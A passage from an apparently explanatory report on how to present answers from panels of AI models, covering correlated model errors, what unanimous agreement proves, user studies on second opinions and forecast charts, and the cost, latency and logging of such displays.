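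Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three copy one shared answer on half of 2,000 questions and answer independently on the rest. On the 1,000 questions where they copy, all three are right on 700 and wrong on 300. On the other 1,000, all three are right on 343 and wrong on 27. They therefore agree on 1,370 questions and are right on 1,043 of those, or 76%.

| How the models answer | How often all three agree | Accuracy when all three agree | Accuracy of a 2–1 majority |
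|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 93% | 70% |
| Half copied | 69% | 76% | 70% |
| Always alike | 100% | 70% | No 2–1 splits |

The more often a panel of models agrees, the weaker each agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. Users are likely to conclude the opposite, because frequent agreement makes a panel look dependable. Agreement that comes from a shared source is sometimes called spurious consensus. Users see the same screen whether three models checked a fact separately or all learned it from the same web page.

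In the half-copied case, a unanimous answer is only six percentage points more likely to be right than a 2–1 majority. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, RAIR was 0.90 when the models were unanimous and 0.46 when they weren't. That difference would be reasonable if the models were independent, but a large overreaction if they shared half their answers.

When models are independent and equally accurate, the strength of a majority vote depends only on its margin. A 4–1 vote is as strong as a 3–0 vote, because the dissenter cancels out one supporter, and a 3–2 vote is as strong as a single model's answer. By this standard, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave 3–2 majorities too little weight. But the calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. If models mostly split on hard questions, a 3–2 majority is less reliable than a single model's overall accuracy suggests, and participants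 were right to be wary of it.

### Shared mistakes in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Models that picked wrong answers at random would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

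Models from the same company shared more errors on both sets. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and other characteristics. Choosing the best models for a panel therefore tends to mean choosing models that make the same errors. Names don't reliably show which models will do this. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

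These percentages don't carry over to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. The important measure there is how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Their rate of agreement doesn't measure this, since accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions.

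Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, two independent models that are each 70% accurate should agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of yes-or-no questions. If they copy a shared answer half the time, they agree on 79%, and their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to multiple-choice questions by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability that each model gives to each option.

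They applied it to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Both this study and the leaderboard comparisons by Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to long written answers.

More recent measurements suggest the problem persists. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. If three models that were each 70% accurate copied a shared answer in 42% of cases, they would be right 78% of the time when all three agreed. So on that benchmark, using models from three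 companies would have added little independence compared with using models from one.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives how much the share of correct models varies by chance when their errors are correlated. The result can be turned into an effective number of independent models:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

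*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between pairs of models' answers was 0.591, so 30 answers provided only about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

| Average correlation | 3 models are worth | 5 models are worth | 30 models are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
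| 0.42 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.591 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

Grouping related models, as suggested earlier for near-duplicates, keeps one supplier from being counted several times, but it doesn't make the groups independent. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than models from different families.

Mixing stronger and weaker models may work better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and openly available ones. By the formula above, one of each provides as much evidence as about 1.9 independent models, which is more than three leading models with a correlation of 0.42 provide. But the formula assumes equal accuracy, and the openly available judges were less accurate on that benchmark. In the study, the panel with the most independent evidence didn't always have the most accurate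 majority vote.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study attributes the poor result to shared errors, but each weaker model's vote also counted as much as the best model's, which would lower the majority's accuracy even if the errors were unrelated. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the minority answers were often worth reading.

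Shared errors also weaken any check by another model. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another's answers overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. A "verified" badge from a fourth model therefore adds less assurance than it seems to.

### When to follow a unanimous panel

Following agreement is calibrated if the panel is more likely to be right than the user in the cases where they disagree. This depends on the user as well as the models. Suppose the three models from the earlier calculation all give the same answer, and the user had chosen the other one. If the user's errors are unrelated to the models', the panel is right this often:

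| | Independent models | Half copied | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right 64% of the time | 88% | 64% | 57% |
| User is right 75% of the time | 81% | 52% | 44% |

In the half-copied case with the less accurate user, for example, the panel is unanimously right and the user wrong on 0.5215 × 0.36 = 18.8% of all questions, while the panel is unanimously wrong and the user right on 0.1635 × 0.64 = 10.5%. The panel is therefore right in 18.8 ÷ (18.8 + 10.5) = 64% of these disagreements.

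The less accurate user should usually follow a unanimous panel, even if its models share many errors. The more accurate user should follow independent models, but would gain almost nothing from following the half-copied ones and would do worse by following models that always answer alike. A display that persuades everyone to follow unanimous panels could therefore help new staff but make experienced staff less accurate.

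Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when the event is rare. Suppose one payment in 50 is fraudulent, and three models with independent errors each correctly classify 70% of fraudulent payments and 70% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, all three would flag 686 of the 2,000 fraudulent ones and 2,646 of the 98,000 honest ones, so a unanimous flag would be right only 21% of the time.

A panel may also deserve more trust for one answer than for the other. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) builds a model of votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and allows errors to be more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. For the developer with the payment code, the models might make unrelated mistakes on safe changes but all miss the same kinds of flaw in unsafe ones. Suppose half of all changes are unsafe and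 each model is right 70% of the time on both kinds, but the models copy one shared answer on half of the unsafe changes and vote independently on all the others. "3 of 3 models agree" would then be a good reason to stop the merge, because three votes for "not safe" are right 95% of the time, but a poor reason to go ahead with it, because three votes for "safe" are right only 68% of the time.

A builder can avoid most of these assumptions by checking past cases with known outcomes. The builder should measure how often unanimous answers were right for each possible answer and, ideally, how often they were right when the user had first disagreed. The display can then replace "3 of 3" with something like "All three models rated this change safe. When they all did so in the past, they were right 68% of the time." This takes a fair number of cases, since even if 68 of 100 unanimous answers were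 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 76%. The estimate for cases where the user first disagreed will be less certain because there will be fewer of them.

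## How many opinions to show, and when

A system that has saved three models' answers can show them every time, show them when the user clicks a button, or show them only when they disagree. The most direct experiments on the first two options found that neither significantly improved accuracy. In nearly all the studies below, people saw separate opinions but never learned how much each had changed a combined output.

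### A second opinion on every case

For *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu and colleagues ran three experiments in which online workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. They all judged the same 20 reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, with help from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. The workers saw the AI's answer from the start and gave no initial answer of their own, so the researchers could not calculate RAIR or RSR. They measured overreliance and underreliance from the final answers alone.

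In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the AI's answer and one from another worker, who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. These second opinions matched the AI's answers on 77% of reviews for one group of participants, 50% for another, and 30% for a third. The table compares each group with the people who saw only the AI's answer, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

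| Measure | Peers agreed on 77% | Peers agreed on 50% | Peers agreed on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 0.26 lower | 0.31 lower | 0.44 lower |
| Underreliance | 0.14 higher | 0.17 higher | 0.22 higher |
| Accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time per review | No significant difference | 0.17 longer | 0.15 longer |
| Confidence in right decisions | No significant difference | No significant difference | 1.08 higher |
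| Confidence in wrong decisions | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The confidence figure looks huge partly because the researchers calculated it from averages for the 20 reviews, which vary much less than individual answers.

With the peers who usually agreed, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the average participant would accept 0.6 fewer wrong answers over 20 reviews but reject 0.9 more right ones. If people reacted the same way to any AI, this display would improve accuracy only for an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time. Lu and colleagues likewise say that the more accurate the AI is, the more likely constant second opinions are to make decisions worse.

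Both effects have the same cause. People followed the AI less when a peer disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Going by the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion would have followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a peer from the first group disagreed, those figures fell to 67% and 55%. When a peer agreed with the AI, people didn't follow it more, and they followed it slightly less when it was wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that people treated the overall rate of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy, and adjusted their reliance on it without working out who was right about a particular review.

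Lu and colleagues report how often the peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Those rates are enough to calculate how much a disagreement should have changed participants' minds.

| Peers agreed with the AI on | Peers' own accuracy | AI right when the peer agreed | AI right when the peer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% of reviews | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| 50% of reviews | 52% | 77% | 73% |
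| 30% of reviews | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The AI was right on 75% of reviews overall, and disagreement from the second or third group of peers gave almost no information about whether the AI was right on a given review, so the best response was to ignore the disagreement. Yet overreliance and underreliance changed most in the third group, whose peers were right less than half the time. Disagreement from the first group was informative, but the AI was still more likely to be right than the peer, so people could benefit from it only by rereading the review and deciding for themselves.

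Few participants seem to have done that. They spent about five to eight seconds on each review, and reading 280 words in eight seconds requires a speed of 2,100 words a minute. Most can't have read the reviews in full, so they had almost nothing but the labels to go on. Lu and colleagues think this resembles how paid data labellers work, but warn that people making high-stakes decisions would probably think harder. A loan officer who spends ten minutes on an application, for example, could use a disagreement to decide what to check.

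The main significance tests also treat all 8,560 decisions as independent observations, although each person made 20 of them. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. The statistical model behind the 67% and 55% figures accounts for repeated answers from the same person, so the finding about how people responded to disagreement is more reliable.

### Opinions labelled as human or AI

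In the second experiment, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. The opinions under both labels were the same human judgements. Again, some participants saw second opinions that usually agreed with the AI, and others saw ones that rarely did.

All four groups with second opinions relied on the AI less than the control group and had higher underreliance. Overreliance fell significantly in three of the four. The label had no significant effect on any measure of reliance, alone or in combination with the rate of agreement. This may be because people mainly noticed whether the two answers matched, and the label didn't change how often the answers matched.

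The result is weaker evidence about real second models, because the "other AI" in this experiment made human mistakes. Two AI models may, for example, fail on the same reviews, while people fail on different ones.

The group most like users of a typical model panel saw a second "AI" that usually agreed with the first. It was the only group in which overreliance didn't fall significantly, and its accuracy was significantly lower than the control group's. This is limited evidence because it comes from one group out of four, and accuracy also fell in the group that saw human-labelled opinions from peers who seldom agreed. But neither experiment suggests that always showing a second model will improve accuracy.

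### A button for a second opinion

If the harm comes from disagreement when the AI is right, it might help to show second opinions only when users have doubts. Lu and colleagues tested this with 336 people. A control group saw only the AI's answer, while two other groups could press a button to see a peer's answer. In one of these groups the peers usually agreed with the AI, and in the other they seldom did.

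The randomised comparison includes everyone who had the button, whether or not they used it. Both groups with the button had higher underreliance than the control group (d = 0.12 with peers who usually agreed and 0.16 with the other peers). Neither overreliance nor accuracy changed significantly. But the button avoided the extra decision time that second opinions had added in the first experiment.

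Only 31 people (34%) in the first group and 44 (39%) in the second ever asked for an opinion. Those who did were not much better than chance at choosing when to ask. In the first group, they asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

Lu and colleagues then looked only at the people who had asked for a second opinion at least once. These people had less education and less knowledge of programming than the others, so the researchers matched each of them with someone similar in the control group. Among the 31 who saw opinions from peers who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, against 61% for their matches, and underreliance wasn't significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% against 69%, not a significant difference. Among the 44 whose peers seldom agreed with the AI, overreliance fell but underreliance rose. The benefit therefore depended on second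 opinions that mostly agreed with the AI, which in this experiment were also the only ones whose disagreements were informative.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one. Matching can balance characteristics people report in a survey, such as age and education, but someone who presses the button may also be more careful or sceptical, and might have caught more mistakes anyway. The randomised comparison is the right one for deciding whether to add a button, because a builder can't choose who will use it.

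The two comparisons are also hard to reconcile. The fall in overreliance explains nearly all of the askers' four-point advantage in accuracy over their matched controls, so their underreliance must have been about the same. Yet underreliance rose in the whole group that was offered the button. If the matched controls were typical, most of that rise came from people who never pressed the button and saw the same advice as the control group. The offer of a second opinion may have made them doubt the first, or the groups may have differed by chance.

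### Several forecasts on one chart

Public health agencies faced a similar choice during the Covid-19 pandemic, when dozens of research groups published forecasts of deaths. A chart could show one combined forecast or a line for each group. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of chart. In their first experiment, 200 people in the United States each saw 16 charts. One showed the median of an ensemble, one showed a 95% confidence interval, and the other 14 showed between two and 15 separate forecasts. For each chart, people rated trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

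People trusted the interval most. Trust was 10.5 points lower for the median alone, 19.5 lower for nine separate forecasts, and 35.9 lower for two. Among the charts with separate forecasts, trust rose with the number of lines and levelled off at around six to nine. But the interval and the median, which people trusted most, also led to some of the worst predictions. Deaths fell by 32% in the two weeks, and people who saw five or more lines were generally more likely to expect a fall.

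In the second experiment, with 299 people, the lines covered a narrower range. The interval and the median again led to worse predictions than most charts with several lines. Trust no longer clearly levelled off in the basic charts. It did level off after about seven forecasts when the researchers added an unusually optimistic one, and after about five when they added a pessimistic one. A chart with two forecasts left 49 of 99 people unsure which way deaths would go, compared with five for the interval. When two models disagree, users can't tell which is the outlier, so two may be the most confusing number to show.

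A third experiment suggests that much of the trust in the interval depended little on what it meant. Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same picture with different labels. Average trust was 51 for the 25% interval label, 53 for 50%, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. A 25% interval should miss the true value three times out of four, yet people trusted it almost as much as a 50% interval.

These charts come close to showing an ensemble's members. Each line was a real forecast from a separate research group, whereas ensemble plots usually show many possible outcomes from one model. The median and the interval came from an ensemble of ten groups' forecasts. However, the researchers chose the lines to cover a range of predictions, so the lines weren't simply the ensemble's ten members. No participant saw the lines and the median together or learned how much any group had affected the median.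 Participants rated charts and predicted a trend but received no advice to accept or reject, so the results concern trust and understanding more than reliance.

Both experiments used a single date, which further weakens the finding about predictions. Deaths happened to fall afterwards, so any chart with a prominent optimistic line had an advantage. People's predictions got worse when the researchers added a pessimistic forecast, but they might have improved if deaths had risen.

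Giving each forecast its own colour lowered trust by about five points compared with grey lines and made no difference to predictions. That drop is small enough to accept if users need to follow the same model from one case to the next. Some users will also make up a reason why models disagree if the display doesn't explain it. For example, 35 people thought the forecasts differed because each covered different states, although the chart's label said it was for the whole country.

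*Striking a Balance* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) took this further in two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, using forecasts from five dates. The experiments compared showing every forecast (24 to 44 lines), showing a summary, and several designs in between. One in-between design groups the forecasts into eight clusters by where they end and shows one line from each. People who saw this selection predicted the outcome best and were least surprised by it, but no design did best on every measure, and charts closer to a summary seemed best for winning trust.

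A selection like this keeps unusual forecasts that a summary would hide. But it gives an outlier and a cluster of 20 near-identical forecasts one line each, so anyone who copies the design should show how many models each line represents. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because Zou and colleagues added the selected-forecast group to the first experiment seven weeks after the other groups.

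Showing only a few forecasts also causes problems. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) found that some readers relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

A display can also combine an interval with individual forecast paths. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes drawing a few randomly chosen paths over the interval, which helped stop officials from misreading the interval's edges as predicted case counts. This finding came from conversations with the officials who used the reports, and the forecasters had no capacity to test it formally.

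### Contradictory answers in text

Reading several written answers takes much more effort than looking at several lines. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages answering the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers edited the passages, which came from ChatGPT, so that right and wrong versions had the same structure and similar supporting details. Participants believed that a single AI assistant had written all the passages, so they were judging one model that contradicted itself rather than a panel of models.

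Lee and colleagues found that people who read contradictory passages thought less of the AI's abilities but scored higher on questions about the content. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. They also estimated that as models become more accurate and contradict themselves less, showing two passages would lower people's opinion of the AI less and improve comprehension more, while showing three would harm both.

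The contradiction probably made people read more closely, and a third passage of up to 180 words may have been too much to read. The result comes from one question that only about a fifth of people in a pilot could answer without help, and the study had 14 arrangements of right and wrong passages, with about 18 people for each. That is too little evidence to conclude that two is the best number of answers for every task, especially since two was the worst number of lines in the forecast charts. The best number may also depend on how long each opinion takes to read, since three short pieces of advice sometimes beat one in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels.

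More recent work also suggests that people notice contradictions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants gave the same answer as a language model about 75% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time when its responses were inconsistent. Participants who first watched a video presenting language models as machines relied less on inconsistent responses than others did. A short, plain description of the models might therefore help users take disagreement seriously.

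### Spread around a single prediction

If several full answers are too much to read, a builder may prefer to plot the spread of the models' scores around the combined score. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) found signs that a wide spread makes people less cautious rather than more. In the study, 95 people estimated apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw a predictive distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible rent was according to the model, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or two-peaked depending on the group.

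People who saw a curve made final estimates that were, on average, at least as close to the model's prediction as those of people who saw no curve, whatever the curve's shape or width. This included the two-peaked curve, which gave almost no probability to the rent marked as the prediction. An ensemble's average can also fall between two peaks. If half the lender's models put an applicant's risk at 20% and the other half at 80%, the average is 50%, which none of the models predicted.

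The abstract overstates the result. The differences between the five groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the groups did not differ significantly in how far people moved from their first estimates (p = 0.17). Each group had only about 19 people, and most participants had worked with machine learning. The researchers also drew the curves by hand, and treated the model's predictions as the true rents when they paid bonuses for accuracy. Following the model therefore always counted as accurate, so the study can't show whether the curves would have led people to follow bad predictions. It does give builders reason to test a spread display before assuming that it makes users careful.

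### Always, on request or only when models disagree

| Choice | Tested in these studies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show a second opinion on every case | Yes, randomised | Less overreliance in most groups, more underreliance, accuracy the same or lower |
| Offer one on request | Yes, randomised | More underreliance, no significant change in overreliance or accuracy |
| Offer one on request, counting only people who asked | Yes, by matching | Less overreliance, and no clear rise in underreliance if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI |
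| Show several forecasts instead of a summary | Yes, randomised | Less trust, better predictions on the date tested |
| Show a selection of forecasts | Yes, partly randomised | Best predictions and least surprise |
| Show opinions only when they disagree | No | Unknown |
| Show one when the AI has low confidence | No, suggested by Lu and colleagues | Unknown |

Showing only disagreements seems an obvious compromise, and the film-review figures suggest it could work when the peers usually agree with the AI. With such peers, a warning would have appeared on 23% of reviews. The AI was right on 57% of those and 80% of the rest, so the warning would have marked answers that were more likely to be wrong. With peers who seldom agreed, a warning would have appeared on 70% of reviews, and the AI's accuracy would have been 74% with a warning and 78% without. Because that difference is so small, users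 would soon have learned to ignore the warning or, worse, would have kept reacting to it.

A builder can make the same comparison using past cases. If the combined output is almost as accurate when the models disagree as when they agree, a warning will mainly lead users to reject good answers. In the earlier example of three models that shared half their answers, the difference was only six percentage points, which is too small to justify interrupting users.

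Hiding agreement can also mislead users. If they know that the system reports disagreements, they will read the absence of a warning as approval, although it could also mean that two models timed out or that the synthesiser missed a conflict. A short line such as "all three models answered, and none objected" rules out a timeout, but it also reports agreement, and the models may agree because they share an error.

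A more basic limit of on-request display is that people have to suspect a problem before they ask. The developer who already believes the payment code is safe has no reason to open a panel showing that one model predicts customers will be charged twice. Warnings like that belong on the main screen. The button is better suited to material for people who already have a question, such as the models' full answers and the passages supporting each point.

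For most systems, the best design to try first is probably a combined answer, with one sentence beside it stating any serious disagreement and the reason for it, and everything else one click away. None of these experiments tested that design, but it addresses the problem that Lu and colleagues identify in their own displays, which gave people a conflicting label and nothing to help them resolve the conflict. They suggest adding the reasons for each opinion and information about when each advisor tends to be wrong.

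Always showing the models' opinions makes more sense when accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one. In the film-review experiment, peers that usually agreed prevented about 0.6 wrong acceptances and caused about 0.9 wrong rejections for every 20 reviews. If people reacted to code reviews the same way, showing the opinions would do more good than harm when a wrong acceptance was more than about one and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Charging customers twice is surely more than one and a half times as harmful as delaying a safe change by an hour.

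## What the display costs to build, run and read

A system that merges three models' answers has to run all three models whether or not users see their separate answers. The cost of the display is only what it adds to that, which can be anything from nothing to many times the cost of the answer. Luyten and colleagues expect systems with several models to need more computation, respond more slowly, be harder to maintain and have a larger carbon footprint. They don't measure these effects, and nearly all of them would occur even if the interface showed a single answer with no mention of the models behind it.

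### How many extra runs a contribution needs

When the combined output is a score, showing each model's contribution takes almost no extra computation, because the lender already has every number it needs. Even with 20 models, an exact Shapley calculation needs about a million weighted averages, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

For merged text, the synthesiser has to write a new text for each group of answers. For n models, the count is:

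syntheses needed = 2ⁿ − n − 1

The n models can form 2ⁿ groups. The empty group needs no synthesis, and neither do the n groups with one model, because that model's answer can be used as it is.

| Models | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley value | Exact Shapley value, 20 runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 6 | 26 | 520 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,013 | 20,260 |

These counts include the text that the user sees. The last column allows for random variation in the synthesiser's writing, with the same 20 runs as in the earlier example about retries. For three models, both rules need the same four texts, so the number of texts is no reason to choose one over the other. For ten models, the Shapley value needs 92 times as many texts as the other rule.

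If single answers skip the synthesiser, and the synthesiser improves the wording of every answer it processes, the second model to join a group gets credit for that improvement. Sending single answers through the synthesiser as well removes this bias but adds n runs.

Calculating a Shapley value also requires giving every text a numerical grade, such as a quality score. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* valued 20 models on 80 two-part questions, with one language model merging the answers and the same model, in a separate role, grading the result. Evaluating one group of models took 320 calls, and the paper estimated that the whole study would need on the order of 100 million calls without reusing earlier results. Reusing them cut the number of distinct evaluations by a factor of 5.4. That much computation may be acceptable for a research project that values models once, but not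 for a display that has to update with each question.

### Cheaper approximations

The easiest way to reduce the number of calls is to store each group's result and reuse it. *llmSHAP (2025)*, which divides credit among parts of a prompt instead of among models, shows that this reduces the calls to about 2ⁿ for n parts. Storing results makes the values repeatable but not more accurate when the synthesiser writes a different text each time, because the calculation will reuse an unusually bad text as often as a typical one.

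Sampling works for larger pools. The builder adds the models one at a time in a random order, notes how much each changes the score, and averages the changes over many orders. Fifty orders of ten models need at most 401 syntheses, compared with 1,013 for the exact calculation. If the texts are graded from 0 to 10 and a model's effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 50 orders has a standard error of about 0.14 points. Models whose values differ by a few tenths of a point could therefore easily swap places in a ranking. Halving the error would take 200 orders, and if the builder reused only the full group's result, that could require up to 1,601 syntheses, more than the exact calculation needs.

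Another approach is to fit a simple formula to the groups already tested, use it to estimate the rest, and correct for its errors. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* reports that in simulations this was usually more accurate than plain sampling, but took five to eight times as long with 64 players. The paper therefore recommends plain sampling in most cases. But the extra time was only about 20 to 30 seconds, which hardly matters when each new group requires hundreds of calls to a language model. Without the correction, a formula that gives each model a fixed contribution would give inaccurate estimates for near-duplicates, because the second copy adds much less than the first.

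*llmSHAP* also describes a sliding window, which tests every combination of a few neighbouring parts of a prompt while holding the others fixed. With ten models and windows of three, this takes at most 64 runs. Models have no natural order, unlike the parts of a prompt, so the result depends on how the builder lists them. Two near-duplicate models that are never in the same window will both look unnecessary, because the calculation never removes them together.

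The builder can also use a cheaper synthesiser or grader. With a cheaper synthesiser, the measured contributions are to a text that users never see. A cheaper grader is less of a problem if it agrees with a better one. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, the grades correlated at about 0.98 with published GPT-4 grades, but this check used the average scores of 20 models on their own answers and didn't include any merged texts.

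### A budget for one question

Suppose the developer's question, including the payment code, is 4,000 tokens long. Each model generates 3,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are hidden reasoning and 1,000 are the visible answer. Hidden reasoning can make up most of the bill, and Google states that its output price includes these tokens. The synthesiser reads the question and all three visible answers. Similarly, one of the systems tested in *LLM CHESS (2025)*, a chess benchmark, joins its models' answers into a single message for a synthesiser.

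The prices are list prices per million tokens. Google's are from August 2026, OpenAI's from September, and those in Anthropic's *Pricing* from November.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input and output price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol answers | 4,000 | 3,000 | $2, $10 | 3.8¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 answers | 4,000 | 3,000 | $4, $20 | 7.6¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash answers | 4,000 | 3,000 | $0.75, $3.75 | 1.4¢ |
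| Claude Opus 5.5 merges the answers | 7,000 | 3,000 | $4, $20 | 8.8¢ |
| **Total** | **19,000** | **12,000** | | **21.6¢** |

The combined answer costs nearly three times as much as an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 alone. The display then adds the following:

| What the display shows | Extra calls | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The three saved answers | 0 | 0¢ |
| A claim trace by Claude Opus 5.5 (4,000 tokens in, 2,000 out) | 1 | 5.6¢ |
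| One text without each model | 3 | 25.2¢ |
| 20 texts for each of the four groups | 79 | $6.71 |

The last two rows leave out the cost of comparing or grading the texts. Claude Haiku 5.5 could do the claim trace for 0.14¢, but the builder would have to check how many more matches it gets wrong.

Measuring contributions properly costs about 31 times as much as the answer, so it makes more sense as an occasional audit than as a routine step for every user. Anthropic halves its prices for batches that can wait, which would bring an audit of 100 saved questions to about $336. Its discount for repeated input doesn't reduce the cost of output, which makes up about 70% of the cost of each rerun. With ten models of this kind, generating one text for every group of them would cost about $97 per question.

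Budgets like this go out of date quickly. Google's price for Gemini 3.7 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% in a single step (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 1¢ per web search, and Google charges 1.4¢ after a free allowance. If each model ran five searches, they would add at most 17¢ to the total, before any charge for reading the results.

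When Perplexity launched Model Council, only subscribers to its Max plan could use it, and only on the web, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. The plan costs $200 a month, according to VentureBeat. That would pay for about 925 combined answers at 21.6¢ each, though Perplexity's own costs may be quite different and the subscription also covers other features.

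### How long users wait

When the models work in parallel, the waiting time is:

waiting time = slowest model's time + synthesiser's time

Suppose GPT-6 Sol takes 8 seconds, Claude Opus 5.5 takes 20, Gemini 3.7 Flash takes 6, and the synthesiser takes 12. The developer waits 32 seconds. Dropping Gemini wouldn't save any time, and neither would a faster version of GPT-6 Sol.

Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 that generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. If generating output takes nearly all of the time, using fast mode for both Claude steps could cut the wait to about 13 seconds and raise the cost to 38¢. The 19 seconds saved are worth about 32¢ for a developer whose time costs $60 an hour, so the extra 16¢ pays off only if the developer would otherwise spend that time waiting.

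Larger panels are also more likely to include a very slow answer. If each model takes more than 30 seconds on 5% of requests, and the delays are unrelated, at least one model will take that long on 14% of requests in a panel of three and on 40% in a panel of ten. A time limit solves this, but the combined answer will sometimes be missing a model.

The system can show each answer as it arrives, which would give the developer something to read after 6 seconds. But the fastest model's answer would then always appear first and could influence how the developer reads the others. A claim trace can load after the final text, so it doesn't need to delay it.

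### What to store

For a score, the lender needs to save each model's output, the weights, the baseline if it shows Shapley values, and the version of every model. A merged answer needs more:

- the full prompt that each model received, including any retrieved documents
- every answer, word for word, and any error message
- the exact model version and settings
- the synthesiser's prompt, with the answers in their original order
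- the final text and the time of each step

The model name in the request isn't enough to identify what produced an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plans to point other names to newer models as they come out, with the price changing to match. If a log contains only one of those names, readers can't tell which model answered last March. Settings matter too, because GPT-5.6 Sol has six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum, and its answers at different levels may have little in common.

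### When a supplier changes a model

Replacing one model with a new version can make several parts of a display wrong at once. The display might say that when all three models agreed in the past, they were right 68% of the time, or that model B overestimates the risk for self-employed applicants. Both statements describe the old panel, and any weights the lender chose using the old model's errors are also out of date. The new version may be more accurate and still make the panel worse if it shares more errors with the other models.

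Luyten and colleagues argue against updating such systems directly while they are in use, because each model needs its own update and validation, and a change can affect each one differently. If each of three suppliers replaces its model every six months, the panel changes every two months on average. In two months, a small lender may not see the 100 or so unanimous cases needed for even a rough estimate of accuracy.

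The builder can keep a fixed set of old cases and run every new version on them before switching. Running 200 questions like the developer's through Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $7.60 at batch prices. Until there are enough new cases, the builder should label the display's accuracy figures as coming from an earlier version, or leave them out.

After a supplier withdraws a component model, the builder can still run the synthesiser on different combinations of the saved answers. If the synthesiser is no longer available, the builder can't find out what it would have produced without a particular model's answer, and can only measure how a different synthesiser's output changes when that answer is removed.

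### When a model doesn't answer

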